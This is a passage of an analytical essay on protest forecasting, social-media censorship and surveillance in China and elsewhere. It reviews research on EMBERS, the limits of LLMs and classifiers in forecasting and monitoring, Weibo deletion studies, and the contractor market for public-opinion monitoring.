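Muthiah and colleagues defend this kind of forecasting by arguing that protests show a government what people care about enough to make sacrifices for. A government that dealt with the grievance in time might make the protest unnecessary. They concede that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse the system. The alerts were detailed enough for that. One automatically written summary predicted a violent protest in Caracas on a given day and listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players". Officials could use such a summary to prepare a concession or an arrest.

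### Newer forecasts

EMBERS depended on people reading newspapers, which is slow and expensive. Automated databases are cheaper, but Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), who included the leader of EMBERS, found them a poor substitute. Across Latin America, the daily protest counts in GDELT and ICEWS had correlations of only about 0.22 and 0.23 with MITRE's record, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only 21% of GDELT's working links to supposed protest reports led to a real, unduplicated protest. A forecasting system tested against such a database may score well by predicting the database's mistakes.

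In recent work, adding text has improved forecasts only modestly. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, forecast whether protesters would block any of six major Bolivian roads and checked the forecasts against official road records for 1,762 days. Their best model combined seasonal patterns with the content of news headlines. When forecasting one day ahead, it gave a day with a roadblock a higher risk than a day without one 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.220, compared with 0.247 for the seasonal model alone. Roadblocks occurred on roughly 40% of days, so forecasting a 40% chance every day would score 0.24, only slightly worse than the best model.

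LLMs did worse than a simple statistical model in a test on forecasting armed conflict, a different problem from forecasting protest. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether deaths would rise sharply in 22 countries over the next 30 days. A logistic regression using eleven figures about recent violence reached an F1 score of 0.402, against 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language coverage. The LLMs were at a disadvantage because they received only the country's name and the dates, but their overall scores fell further when Nemkova added recent counts of violent events. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

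The authorities' own actions can also affect whether people protest. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) describes a model that explained about 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising. Its best predictor was the recent history of visible state brutality. Police who use violence in response to a protest forecast may therefore cause more protests.

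Forecasts can also prevent the events they predict, which makes their accuracy harder to measure. If police close a square because of an alert and nobody comes, the alert counts as a false positive even if a protest would otherwise have taken place. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible even when predictions affect the outcome, but also that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, an office could forecast that there will be no protest and make the forecast come true by having the organisers detained. EMBERS presumably suffered less from this problem, because its alerts went to American analysts and not to the police in Caracas.

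### The blank-paper protests

An answer key like MITRE's would be hard to compile in China. David Lazer, one of Wang and Kennedy's co-authors, told Northeastern University that an event will not appear in any of these databases if no newspaper or similar outlet reports it. Researchers have tried to predict Chinese protests from Weibo posts instead, but censorship also affects which posts remain.

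In November 2022, after nearly three years of lockdowns under the "zero-Covid" policy, protests broke out across China. Many people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write that the movement had grown over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance, and ended in direct criticism of the central leadership. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid restrictions.

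Neither Carrozza and colleagues nor the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law offers evidence of what monitoring offices told their superiors, so their work does not show that the monitoring systems failed to foresee the protests. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) cites the blank sheets as a sign that the government can react sluggishly to new forms of dissent, but it could have reacted slowly even after good warnings. Officials may have known how angry people were without knowing on which day or in which city they would protest, as with EMBERS and the Brazilian bus fares. They may also have had an accurate forecast and been unwilling to abandon the policy that people were angry about.

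Heavy censorship and surveillance did not prevent the protests from becoming a nationwide movement. Carrozza and colleagues suggest some reasons. People can organise by word of mouth and through groups that meet in person, and a post may reach many readers in the hours before a censor deletes it. People can then infer from its disappearance that something important has happened.

### The calibration dilemma

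Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, see the protests as an example of a general problem with choosing a threshold. False positives lead the state to punish harmless people, who may then turn against it, and false negatives leave real opponents free to organise. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering will not remove it, particularly where real threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures.

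Suppose a state monitors 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people organising protests. Its software catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 90 organisers and 9,999 other people. With a stricter threshold, it might flag 50 organisers and about 100 other people.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 90 | 50 |
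| Organisers missed | 10 | 50 |
| Other people flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Organisers as a share of everyone flagged | 0.9% | about 33% |

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of organisers caught and f the share of other people wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged people who are organisers = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

With the looser threshold, b is 0.0001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.009. A seller could truthfully call this system 99% accurate, since it classifies about 990,000 of the million accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

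This is also why EMBERS's success doesn't carry over to finding individuals. EMBERS forecast events that happened hundreds of times a month, so a reasonable guess was often right, whereas in the example only one account in 10,000 belongs to an organiser.

A state with many sources of data and enough staff can make this problem much smaller than the table suggests by checking flagged accounts a second time. If a second test, just as good as the looser one, were applied only to the 10,089 flagged accounts, it would leave 81 organisers and about 100 other people flagged, a far better result than either threshold in the table gives. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. A human reviewer who sees the same sarcastic post may well make the same mistake as the software, while phone records or an informant would add new information.

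Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe "threshold whiplash", in which local officials tighten controls to meet Beijing's targets until a backlash forces a sudden loosening. They cite the end of zero-Covid as an example. It fits the pattern of rigid local enforcement and abrupt retreat, but it is weak evidence about thresholds in software used to identify dissidents, because relaxing health restrictions is different from raising the score at which the software flags an account as dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention that economic and administrative strain put pressure on the government.

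### A poor predictor can still frighten people

The 9,999 false positives are a problem for a government that minds accusing innocent people, but they may be useful to one that doesn't. If police visit 10,000 homes, nearly all the people they question will have organised nothing, but they will tell their relatives and colleagues about the visit, and some of those may then decide not to share a petition. The chilling effect depends on what people believe the system can do, and random mistakes may make the system more frightening, because nobody knows how to avoid a visit.

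Anastasopoulos partly accepts this. In a University of Georgia summary of the research, he says that much of AI's power for authoritarian leaders comes from people's belief that it sees everything, which he and Lian call the "panopticon bluff". They expect fear to fade once people learn how easily they can evade the software. That may be true of people who have avoided detection, but it is less reassuring to someone the police have already visited, even if the visit was based on a bad prediction.

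The evidence is mixed on whether surveillance intimidates people out of protesting. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in incidents of public dissent. They also accept that surveillance may be suppressing other dissent, and a count of protests cannot measure dissent that never happened. According to ScienceBlog, a study by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology where there was more unrest, and described a cycle in which using the technology suppresses dissent. Cameras identify people who have already gone out to protest, so the study provides little evidence about whether software can identify future protesters from their posts.

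Intimidation also takes staff. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because rulers still depend on people who may shirk, defect or disobey. In the example above, the police would have 10,089 accounts to follow up with a loose threshold and about 150 with a strict one.

### The authoritarian data problem

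The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that classifiers' error rates rise with repression. Classifiers need examples of forbidden speech, but people who fear punishment stop posting it or disguise it. His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain, and the worse the software performs. Yang reports that the accuracy of censorship falls as repression increases, especially during political crises.

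The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) describes the experiments behind this argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content. Training on more of this censored material improved accuracy only negligibly, but adding posts by Chinese-language users on Twitter, where people could discuss similar subjects more openly, improved it significantly. Censors in China may therefore benefit from free speech abroad. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data also flow the other way, so censorship and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies.

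Law is more doubtful about adding foreign data. He writes that political discussion on Western platforms often differs from the coded language of Weibo and WeChat, and that in academic simulations the added data did not offset the bias. Both accounts can be right, since a significant improvement may still leave a large gap. Law therefore advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the puns and homophones common at home, so that they do not give the censors examples.

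The blank sheet of paper is an extreme case of the problem. Deleted posts would have contained few earlier examples of it for training a classifier, and a rule against pictures of white paper would also catch stationery advertisements. Once censors had noticed the symbol, however, they could search for it like any other, so the lack of earlier examples gives protesters some time, perhaps hours or days.

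Yang's experiments measured how well software recognises posts that a censor would want to remove, not how well it forecasts protest. Self-censorship probably makes early-warning systems less accurate too, because if frightened people stop complaining online, the system's index falls even though their grievances remain.

### What happened to sentiment during an uprising

Software can misjudge public sentiment in a crisis even where people speak fairly openly. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from Bangladesh between 5 July and 31 August 2024. In those eight weeks a student-led uprising grew, the country had an internet blackout, the government fell, and floods followed. Fourteen native speakers labelled the comments as positive, negative or neutral, and could see the post each comment answered.

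The researchers trained classifiers on comments up to 5 August and tested them on the following weeks. F1 scores were 19 to 28 points lower than in an ordinary test, in which training and test comments came from the same period. The accuracy of the best classifier, BanglaBERT, fell from 74.7% to 54.8% during the floods. By the study's counts, 56.5% of comments in that phase were negative, so labelling every comment negative would have been slightly more accurate. Some of the drop may be due to there being less training data by early August, but a real monitoring office would have had the same shortage.

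The human labels show a more serious problem with treating negative sentiment as a measure of danger, because the share of negative comments was lowest in the three weeks before the government fell. It was 48% in the first of the five phases, fell to 39% during the crackdown and blackout from 16 July to 4 August, and rose to 44% in the days after the collapse. The labelling rules probably explain part of this, because they count hope and solidarity as positive, so a comment cheering on the protesters would lower the negative share. The blackout must also have changed who could comment.

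Alim and colleagues conclude that sentiment changed abruptly around major events, with the largest shifts before and after the period from 5 to 10 August. Their effect sizes are hard to reconcile with their counts, which seem more reliable. The paper reports almost no difference between the crackdown and the floods, although the negative share was 39% in one and 56% in the other.

### Do language models solve the data problem?

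The Bangladesh study also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated LLM, which labelled 76.0% of the comments correctly after seeing only seven examples in its prompt. This was slightly better than BanglaBERT, which had trained on about 140,000 labelled comments. A censor with an LLM no longer has to wait for thousands of examples of a new slogan. The censor can describe the blank sheets in a sentence and ask the model to find posts about them.

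This eases one part of the data problem, the shortage of labelled examples, and current models are probably better at it than GPT-4o-mini. But they may still need a person to notice the new symbol first. Alim and colleagues found that LLMs missed sarcasm and indirect political references. One model took "Ah, what a matter of pride!" as praise, although the comment was about a report that the prime minister's former office assistant had become immensely rich. The researchers also did not repeat their cross-phase test with the LLMs, so it is unclear how much an uprising would reduce the models' accuracy.

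Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on open-source LLMs and commercial AI systems, and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhances and constrains the use of AI for repression. An essay from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, goes further, claiming that changes to algorithms, computing power or data volume will not be enough to solve the problem. That claim now looks too strong for the task of recognising forbidden posts, given what an LLM can do with seven examples and a large store of foreign text.

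It is more convincing about opinions that people keep to themselves. An LLM can explain a pun once somebody has posted it, but it has little evidence of what people think when they are too frightened to post. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments have an older way to learn what such people think, which is to run opinion polls quietly and show the results only to officials.

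## What Weibo deletes, reports and leaves up

A government can learn about people's grievances sooner by letting them complain online than by running secret polls, which are slow and cover only the questions pollsters thought to ask. This helps explain why Chinese censors have left so much criticism online. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2009 to 2017, and the state tightened its controls during and after those years.

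### Which posts disappeared

Censors often delete a post before a researcher can read it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, got around this with software that, in the first half of 2011, copied posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared and then repeatedly checked whether they were still online. The software was faster than the censors, who worked largely by hand and made most deletions within 24 hours. The study covered blogs and forums but left out Weibo and similar services for very short posts.

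The researchers analysed 127,283 posts on 85 subjects, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13% of posts on average. The researchers traced 87 bursts of discussion to the events behind them, and compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same subject at other times. For events with "collective action potential", such as riots and protests, the deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 points for other news.

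Censors deleted about 80% of posts discussing Ai's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in the city of Fuzhou, whether the posts supported or criticised the state. In discussions of the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they deleted about 10% of both supportive and critical posts. One deleted post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised official compensation for demolished homes. A post that survived named the Yulin government, accused it of shameless greed and claimed that all its officials had mistresses. Criticism of the censors themselves was an exception, and they always deleted it at a high rate.

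King and colleagues conclude that the censors aimed to stop people from acting together, and that the leadership did not worry much about looking bad. Censors removed not only calls to protest but also posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, apparently because the rumour had sent crowds out to buy salt.

The 2011 data could not include posts that a site blocked before publication. To capture those, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote 1,200 posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* and submitted them to 100 sites, including Weibo, between April and July 2013. Each account submitted two posts, which either supported the government over a protest and criticised it over a policy, or did the reverse. The researchers assigned these pairs at random, so differences between accounts or sites could not explain the results. Posts about collective action were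 roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other current events. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference.

Two-thirds of the sites automatically held at least some submissions for review. The sites held 40% of the team's posts and never published 63% of those, so about a quarter of the posts never reached the public. The filters relied on keywords and were inaccurate. They held more posts in favour of a new anti-corruption policy than posts against it, apparently because the favourable ones used the word "corruption" more often. Human censors made the accurate decisions. When the team set up its own website to learn how censorship software operates, the software supplier's staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

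### Is protest the whole explanation?

The result depends partly on how the researchers defined collective action. They included any event involving a person who had organised protests before, so posts about Ai's arrest and his 2013 album both counted. Many people would call a dissident's arrest a political matter even if nobody gathered in the street. Some cases did fit the researchers' theory better than the alternative. In December 2013, for example, Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the news to argue about corruption, house prices and the lack of elections. Censors deleted an estimated 18% of the posts that criticised Xi and 14% of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error.

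Later work on protests suggests that criticism of the regime matters more to censors than earlier research implied. In *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt listed 3,107 protests in three Chinese megacities from 2014 to 2016. Social media recorded ten times as many of them as dissident websites did, and 74 times as many as the domestic news. The researchers found much less censorship than they had expected, except of protests that challenged the regime. They also cite an estimate that censors delete under 7% of protest-related Weibo posts after publication.

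These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because King and colleagues studied bursts of discussion, which a dozen builders demanding their wages may never cause. But they do suggest that censors tolerated many ordinary protests and cared about what the protesters wanted. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, compares the collective-action explanation with a rival view, that the Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations differ in principle, but both would give censors a reason to suppress news of a march against one-party rule.

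### What the state could learn

Weibo's surviving posts contained a lot of useful information. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) analysed 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013, which they estimate to be about 95% of all posts on the platform. The company that downloaded the posts checked the most-followed users at least once a day and the least-followed once a week, so it missed some posts that censors deleted quickly. The economists searched the collection for about 5,000 political and social keywords and found 2.5 million posts with words for protest, 1.3 million with words for strikes and 5.3 million with words for corruption.

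The real numbers are smaller because keywords are ambiguous. Only 317 of the 1,000 "protest" posts that the researchers read were about protests, which suggests about 800,000 real protest posts in total. The Chinese word for a sit-in also means sitting quietly, and many of the posts seem to have quoted a proverb about sitting quietly and reflecting on one's own faults. Words typical of the "strike" posts included "computer" and "driven nuts", presumably because people used "strike" to say that their computers had stopped working.

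Qin and colleagues then tested a very simple early-warning system on 316 prefectures, the level of government below the province, from 2010 to 2012. It raised an alert whenever anyone in a prefecture used a strike keyword. It gave a day's warning of 115 of the 130 strikes on a list based on reports by Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster. But it raised 104,241 alerts, an average of almost one every three days in each prefecture, and only about one in 900 came before a strike on the list.

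Somebody would therefore have to read the posts behind each alert. The economists did this for the 100 cases with the most strike posts. In about two hours, they found 23 strikes from their list and 14 that the list had missed. At that speed, checking three years of alerts for the whole country would take 2,080 hours, or about one person's working year. The estimate assumes that a reader could recognise a coming strike from the one or two posts of a quiet day, but the economists did not test this. By this estimate, a local office would have only a few minutes' reading a week, and the workload would still be small if the true figure were ten times higher.

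In 2013 people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a local plant for paraxylene, a chemical used in making plastics. Warned by these posts, the city government made that weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The warning helped the government prevent a large protest but did not address people's objections to the plant.

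The posts also exposed some corrupt officials, but not reliably. The economists compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 similar officials who did not. Two to seven months before the charge, the officials who were later charged appeared in an average of 3.9 posts containing corruption words, and the others in 0.4. But investigating everyone with at least one such post would have picked out 67 of the charged officials (34%) and 125 of the others (26%), which is only slightly better than choosing names at random. A few officials who attracted many posts presumably account for most of the gap in the averages. Some of the 125 may also have been corrupt without facing charges.

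Qin and colleagues argue that open discussion on Weibo aids surveillance, especially the central government's surveillance of local officials. Local leaders control the local press and can distort the reports they send upwards, but they have less control over Weibo. They were also the main targets of users' complaints. Qin and colleagues estimate that 4.4% of posts mentioning county Party secretaries discussed specific cases of corruption, compared with 0.23% of posts mentioning Xi. People who wrote about protests or corruption kept posting roughly as much as other users, which the researchers take as evidence that the state did not punish them on a large scale. Their data could reveal a closed account, but not a police visit after which the user kept posting on other subjects.

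### What leaving posts up costs the state

The same posts also reach people with similar grievances elsewhere. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that Weibo spread protests and strikes from one city to another despite censorship.

This is difficult to prove, because cities whose residents talk to each other online often have similar industries and problems, and might protest at the same time anyway. The researchers measured the connection between two cities by how often users in one reposted messages from the other, leaving out messages about protests and strikes. For each city i on each day, they then calculated its exposure to protests elsewhere:

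sᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ × yⱼ

Here yⱼ is the number of protests in another city j over the previous two days, and fᵢⱼ is the strength of the Weibo connection between the two cities. The researchers estimated how strongly this exposure predicted a protest in city i, first for 2006 to 2009 and then for 2010 to 2013, when Weibo use took off. The estimated effect was 0.03 in the earlier period and 0.17 in the later one. This suggests that shared problems were not the whole explanation, because they should also have made protests spread between the same cities before they had Weibo.

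The difference of 0.14 means that for every 100 protests, Weibo led to a protest in about 14 more cities within two days, an increase of 28% over the usual level. When the calculation tracked the growth of the connections over time, the increases were 34% for protests and 21% for strikes. The effect faded within a week.

The before-and-after comparison would be misleading if something else had brought the same cities closer together just as Weibo arrived. To check for this, the researchers predicted Weibo connections from the cities where students had gone to university in 2005 and 2009, since students were early users and kept in touch with people at home. The result for protests held, but the result for strikes was no longer statistically significant, so it is less certain.

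Small effects of this kind can add up, because each new protest may set off others. In simulations of 2013, the year's largest wave of protests reached 28 cities in one week with Weibo and 11 without it. Weibo also spread protests from one cause to another, such as from corruption to pollution.

Very few of the posts helped people organise protests. Among 1,000 posts with protest keywords, 15 called for action and only two gave a time and place. Far more described the cause of a protest or expressed anger and sympathy. People may have protested because they shared this anger, or because news of other protests led them to think the authorities were tolerating protests for the moment.

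Qin and colleagues therefore see an unavoidable trade-off. A post about unpaid wages shows the government where workers are angry, but it also shows other workers that others share their anger. But a platform might avoid this trade-off by keeping the post for officials and hiding it from everyone else, at least until people noticed that nobody ever replied to them.

### Who gets reported

Weibo's staff deleted posts, but they also chose which users and discussions to report to the government, so a post left up may still have drawn official attention. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used leaked company records to study these choices and found that reports depended more on the user's influence than on the subject. Staff often did not report posts about a strike or a political dissident unless these had spread widely or came from an influential user. They did report viral discussions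 that ridiculed top leaders, even when there was no sign of a protest.

Even if censors deleted criticism of leaders no more often than praise, as the earlier research suggests, a popular critic could still come to the attention of officials. The records show whom the company reported. Gallagher and Miller infer that officials probably repressed these users or tried to win them over, but they do not count how many users experienced each outcome.

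Miller's remark to ChinaFile about watching 500 people instead of 50,000 reposts closely matches the official advice. One government manual that he and Gallagher examined covers more than 30 online incidents from 2011 and 2012. In those incidents, 305 users wrote two-thirds of the 7,584 posts reposted more than 500 times. The manual recommends keeping in close contact with such users, asking for their suggestions and inviting them to visit public projects. Another manual advises officials to support people with "correct" opinions and repress those with "wrong" ones.

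The government also sent instructions to Sina, the company behind Weibo. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The Business of Censorship* (2016) describes logs of the orders that Weibo's censorship managers gave their staff. According to a former employee, a government-relations specialist at Sina received the authorities' demands and passed them on. When the publisher of the Beijing News threatened to resign over an order to reprint an article, the logs show that managers told staff the news "must be completely killed". Liu Lipeng, who became a Weibo content reviewer straight out of college in 2011, told Radio Free Asia (RFA) that he had expected to look for things like hate speech and pornography. In RFA's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*, he describes learning to issue warnings, delete posts and close accounts as part of a system connected to propaganda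 and domestic security.

### Tighter controls

Much of this evidence describes a more permissive Weibo than today's. From March 2012 the authorities required users to give platforms their real identities, although companies had still not fully carried out the rule three years later. In 2015 Qin and colleagues rechecked a sample of 156,553 posts on sensitive subjects and found that 27% had been deleted, either by censors or by users. The spread of protests through Weibo was about half as strong in 2014 to 2017 as in the previous four years, and the researchers think stricter control was probably the reason. The spread of strikes hardly changed, perhaps because the government considered them less threatening.

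The state also acted against people and platforms that had not called for any protest. In 2016 police detained Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, the couple who ran Wickedonna, a blog that compiled reports of unrest from Weibo and other platforms. The blog was one of the sources for the economists' strike data. In April 2018 the government closed Neihan Duanzi, an app for jokes and videos that rarely carried political criticism. Its users had begun to meet in person and to recognise one another in traffic by honking in code. Gallagher and Miller see the closure as an attempt to shrink any large public space outside official control before it became a threat.

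The deletion rates of 2011 and 2013 are therefore a poor guide to what a critic of Xi could safely write now. The central government probably still has an incentive to let people complain about local officials, since it needs to know what those officials are doing, but self-censorship limits what it can learn from complaints.

### Complaints that get an answer

The best argument for monitoring is that officials sometimes help people who complain. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in a field experiment published in 2016 as *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*. They sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 Chinese county governments through official websites. About a third replied to the basic request. Adding a threat of either collective action or a complaint to a higher level of government raised the reply rate by roughly ten percentage points. Claiming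 to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no clear difference. Threats of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly.

The experiment measured replies, and a polite reply may not benefit anyone. The messages also went directly to the governments, whereas on Weibo an office has to find the complaint. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), by Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, comes closer on both points. It reports an experiment in which the researchers arranged for citizens to complain about Chinese firms that had broken emission limits. Public complaints to regulators on social media substantially reduced both violations and pollution, so officials' attention to social media gave people living near those factories cleaner air or water. Private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added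 likes and reposts to a complaint.

A government that ignored Weibo would not provide these benefits, but they depend on pressure, which also attracts censors. If the woman who complained about her father's six hours in a hospital corridor writes alone, officials may ignore her. If she adds that other families will join her outside the hospital, officials are more likely to reply, but her post is also more likely to be deleted. If the post goes viral before it is deleted, the platform may report her.

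Fear of a protest may influence a county official much as fear of losing an election influences a mayor elsewhere. But a voter doesn't have to risk a visit from the police, and a vote counts the same however few followers the voter has. The woman has no right to an answer in this system and can't challenge a refusal. She can threaten to tell the county's superiors, but that won't help if her complaint is about the central government.

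## The Chinese market for monitoring services

Chinese officials often pay companies to find online complaints and suggest what to do about them. On 7 February 2020, a few hours after the announcement that the Wuhan eye doctor Li Wenliang had died of COVID-19, the company Warming High-Tech was writing a "Special Report on Major Internet Sentiment" for "relevant central authorities". Police had punished Li for "spreading rumours" after he warned colleagues about the new disease. ChinaFile found that the company had been tracking mentions of his name for several days before his death set off widespread grief and anger.

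Warming advised officials to increase support for the affected regions and respond promptly to the public's demands. It also suggested gradually relaxing precautions elsewhere so that businesses could reopen, although the company could not determine from posts about Li's death whether that was safe. The rest of its advice was about how the story was told. It said officials should affirm Li's contribution to fighting the epidemic, and quickly find and shut down rumours and malicious information from foreign forces. Since the police had treated Li's own warning as a rumour, officials following this advice could easily have silenced another doctor who tried to warn the public.

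### What officials ask for

ChinaFile studied the market through the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website where state and Party offices advertise for bids. According to its *Methodology*, ChinaFile searched notice titles and buyers' names for terms related to public opinion, public sentiment and online commenting. The search found 3,108 notices posted between 9 January 2007 and 23 August 2020. About 600 had attachments, some of which explained in detail what the office wanted and why.

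There were fewer purchases than notices, because one purchase may produce an announcement, an amendment and a result. Only 1,271 notices recorded the award of a contract. But ChinaFile thinks its figures are probably too low, because the search left out provincial procurement sites, and some offices buy without advertising or later remove their notices. The notices also record what an office wanted, and the contractor may have delivered less.

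Propaganda departments appeared most often among the awarded contracts, followed by the police. Other buyers included courts, prosecutors, hospitals, universities, tax offices and the Export-Import Bank of China. Most wanted to know what people were saying about them. In 2017 the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a city in Gansu province, explained that negative opinion about the city was growing by the day and that its staff could not keep up with so many websites. These are some of the other requests ChinaFile found:

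| Buyer | Year | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Traffic Police | 2019 | At least three analysts on duty day and night, and an estimated 10 to 15 "sensitive" bulletins a day |
| State Taxation Administration | 2017 | A team of ten working in three shifts around the clock |
| Gansu provincial government | 2018 | A package to follow opinion of leaders and "maintain leaders' good images" |
| Liucheng county propaganda department | 2019 | One system for the whole county, with a ranking of departments by popularity |
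| Beijing High People's Court | 2019 | 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 on other sites, from which its commenters could post |

ChinaFile focuses more on what offices wanted than on what they paid. According to an article carried by the Turkistan Times, the propaganda department of Fuzhou advertised in December 2020 for a $236,000 system to monitor Facebook and Twitter as well as Chinese platforms. The system's reports to the national internet regulator were to include details of individual users. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) values the whole industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

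### Why they hire contractors

The book *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) draws on a similar number of procurement documents, more than 3,000, and a dozen interviews. Ong and colleagues agree with ChinaFile that the state depends on companies for much of this work, but explain it a little differently. ChinaFile emphasises that there are more posts than public employees can read. They emphasise technical skills that the state lacks, and argue that buying them allows it to fine-tune its repression. Ong writes in her essay that contractors let some discussion continue while stopping the rest. A government that could do this reliably would still learn from some complaints while removing those it fears.

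Both studies rely on procurement records, so they may have the same gaps. Ohlberg (2026) points out in *Outsourcing Influence* that military and intelligence units usually don't publish details of what they buy. Ohlberg also co-wrote the ChinaFile investigation.

*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) draws on three months of research in 2022 at the internet regulator's office in "District T", an urban county in eastern China with over half a million residents, and on interviews with 42 current and former staff. The office's seven permanent employees had to watch more than 60 platforms, and limits on government staffing prevented it from hiring more. Few Chinese officials have technical training, so the seven probably could not have built their own software. Both the staffing limits and the lack of technical skill could therefore explain why the office subscribed to a commercial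 service.

The sociologist Rui Hou (2018) traces the industry's official acceptance to a 2009 central policy that encouraged agencies to outsource information work to private companies. Ohlberg adds that the State Council's 2016 notice on answering public opinion increased demand.

### State newspapers and software firms

In China's business records, Hou found more than 900 companies that offered internet surveillance or owned the copyright in software for it. A product manager told him that over 2,000 companies were selling to the government. No single company dominates, and government offices often hire local firms.

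Many of the sellers belong to state media, and the best known is the monitoring office of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Hou reports that as of 2012 the office had revenue of about $29 million and was the second-largest source of income for the newspaper's online company. At first, media companies had to pay technology firms or universities to analyse the data. The media companies offered experience in interpreting central policy, which is valuable to a county official who needs to know how Beijing will react to a scandal.

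*People's Daily* also helps to train workers for the market in which its own affiliate competes. Since 2013, its monitoring centre and an agency of the labour ministry have run courses for "Internet Public Opinion Analysts". ChinaFile found two notices that required official certification.

Media companies that sell monitoring services to governments have a conflict of interest. A resident whose complaint the county has ignored might hope that a national newspaper will cover it, but the county may already be a client of that newspaper's monitoring business. According to Hou, media companies also use their own outlets to help government clients counter negative information and spread positive stories.

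Technology firms sell mainly software. One of them, Eefung, is based in Hunan province and has a joint data-processing research centre with the military's National University of Defense Technology. Its products appear in a 2017 notice from the traffic police of Lanzhou, who wanted to follow mentions of their office on four microblogging services, major news sites and a range of forums. The police planned to have human commenters at the city's Internet News Center post responses by hand, while Eefung's "Eagle" software would detect negative information by its meaning and slow its spread with automatic replies and upvotes for other posts. The notice contains no evidence of how well Eagle worked.

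In District T, the office gives its supplier, Public Opinion Assistant, a list of keywords that includes the names of the district, its leaders, universities and landmarks, along with the puns people use to avoid censorship. Every morning, staff read the posts the program has flagged. If they think a post needs action, they forward the link to colleagues, who try to get the post taken down. The software also produces daily, weekly and monthly reports with charts, trending topics and policy suggestions. The reports imitate the style of official documents, so staff have little to change before sending them to their superiors.

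The company sells separate packages for districts, prefectures and provinces, with different limits on the number of devices and keywords. Its advertisements claim that it scans over 180 million posts a day and can process 20 million a minute, which would let it finish a day's posts in nine minutes. Neither figure measures how many alerts are correct or how many important posts the software misses. The company also claims that its algorithms judge posts as well as human moderators do, but Zhang and colleagues report this as an advertising claim and did not test it.

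### From monitoring to persuasion

GoLaxy, which grew out of a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, began with monitoring. According to Ohlberg, in 2009 it was selling a system for detecting and managing public-opinion crises. Its promotional material used the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder made infants ill, as an example.

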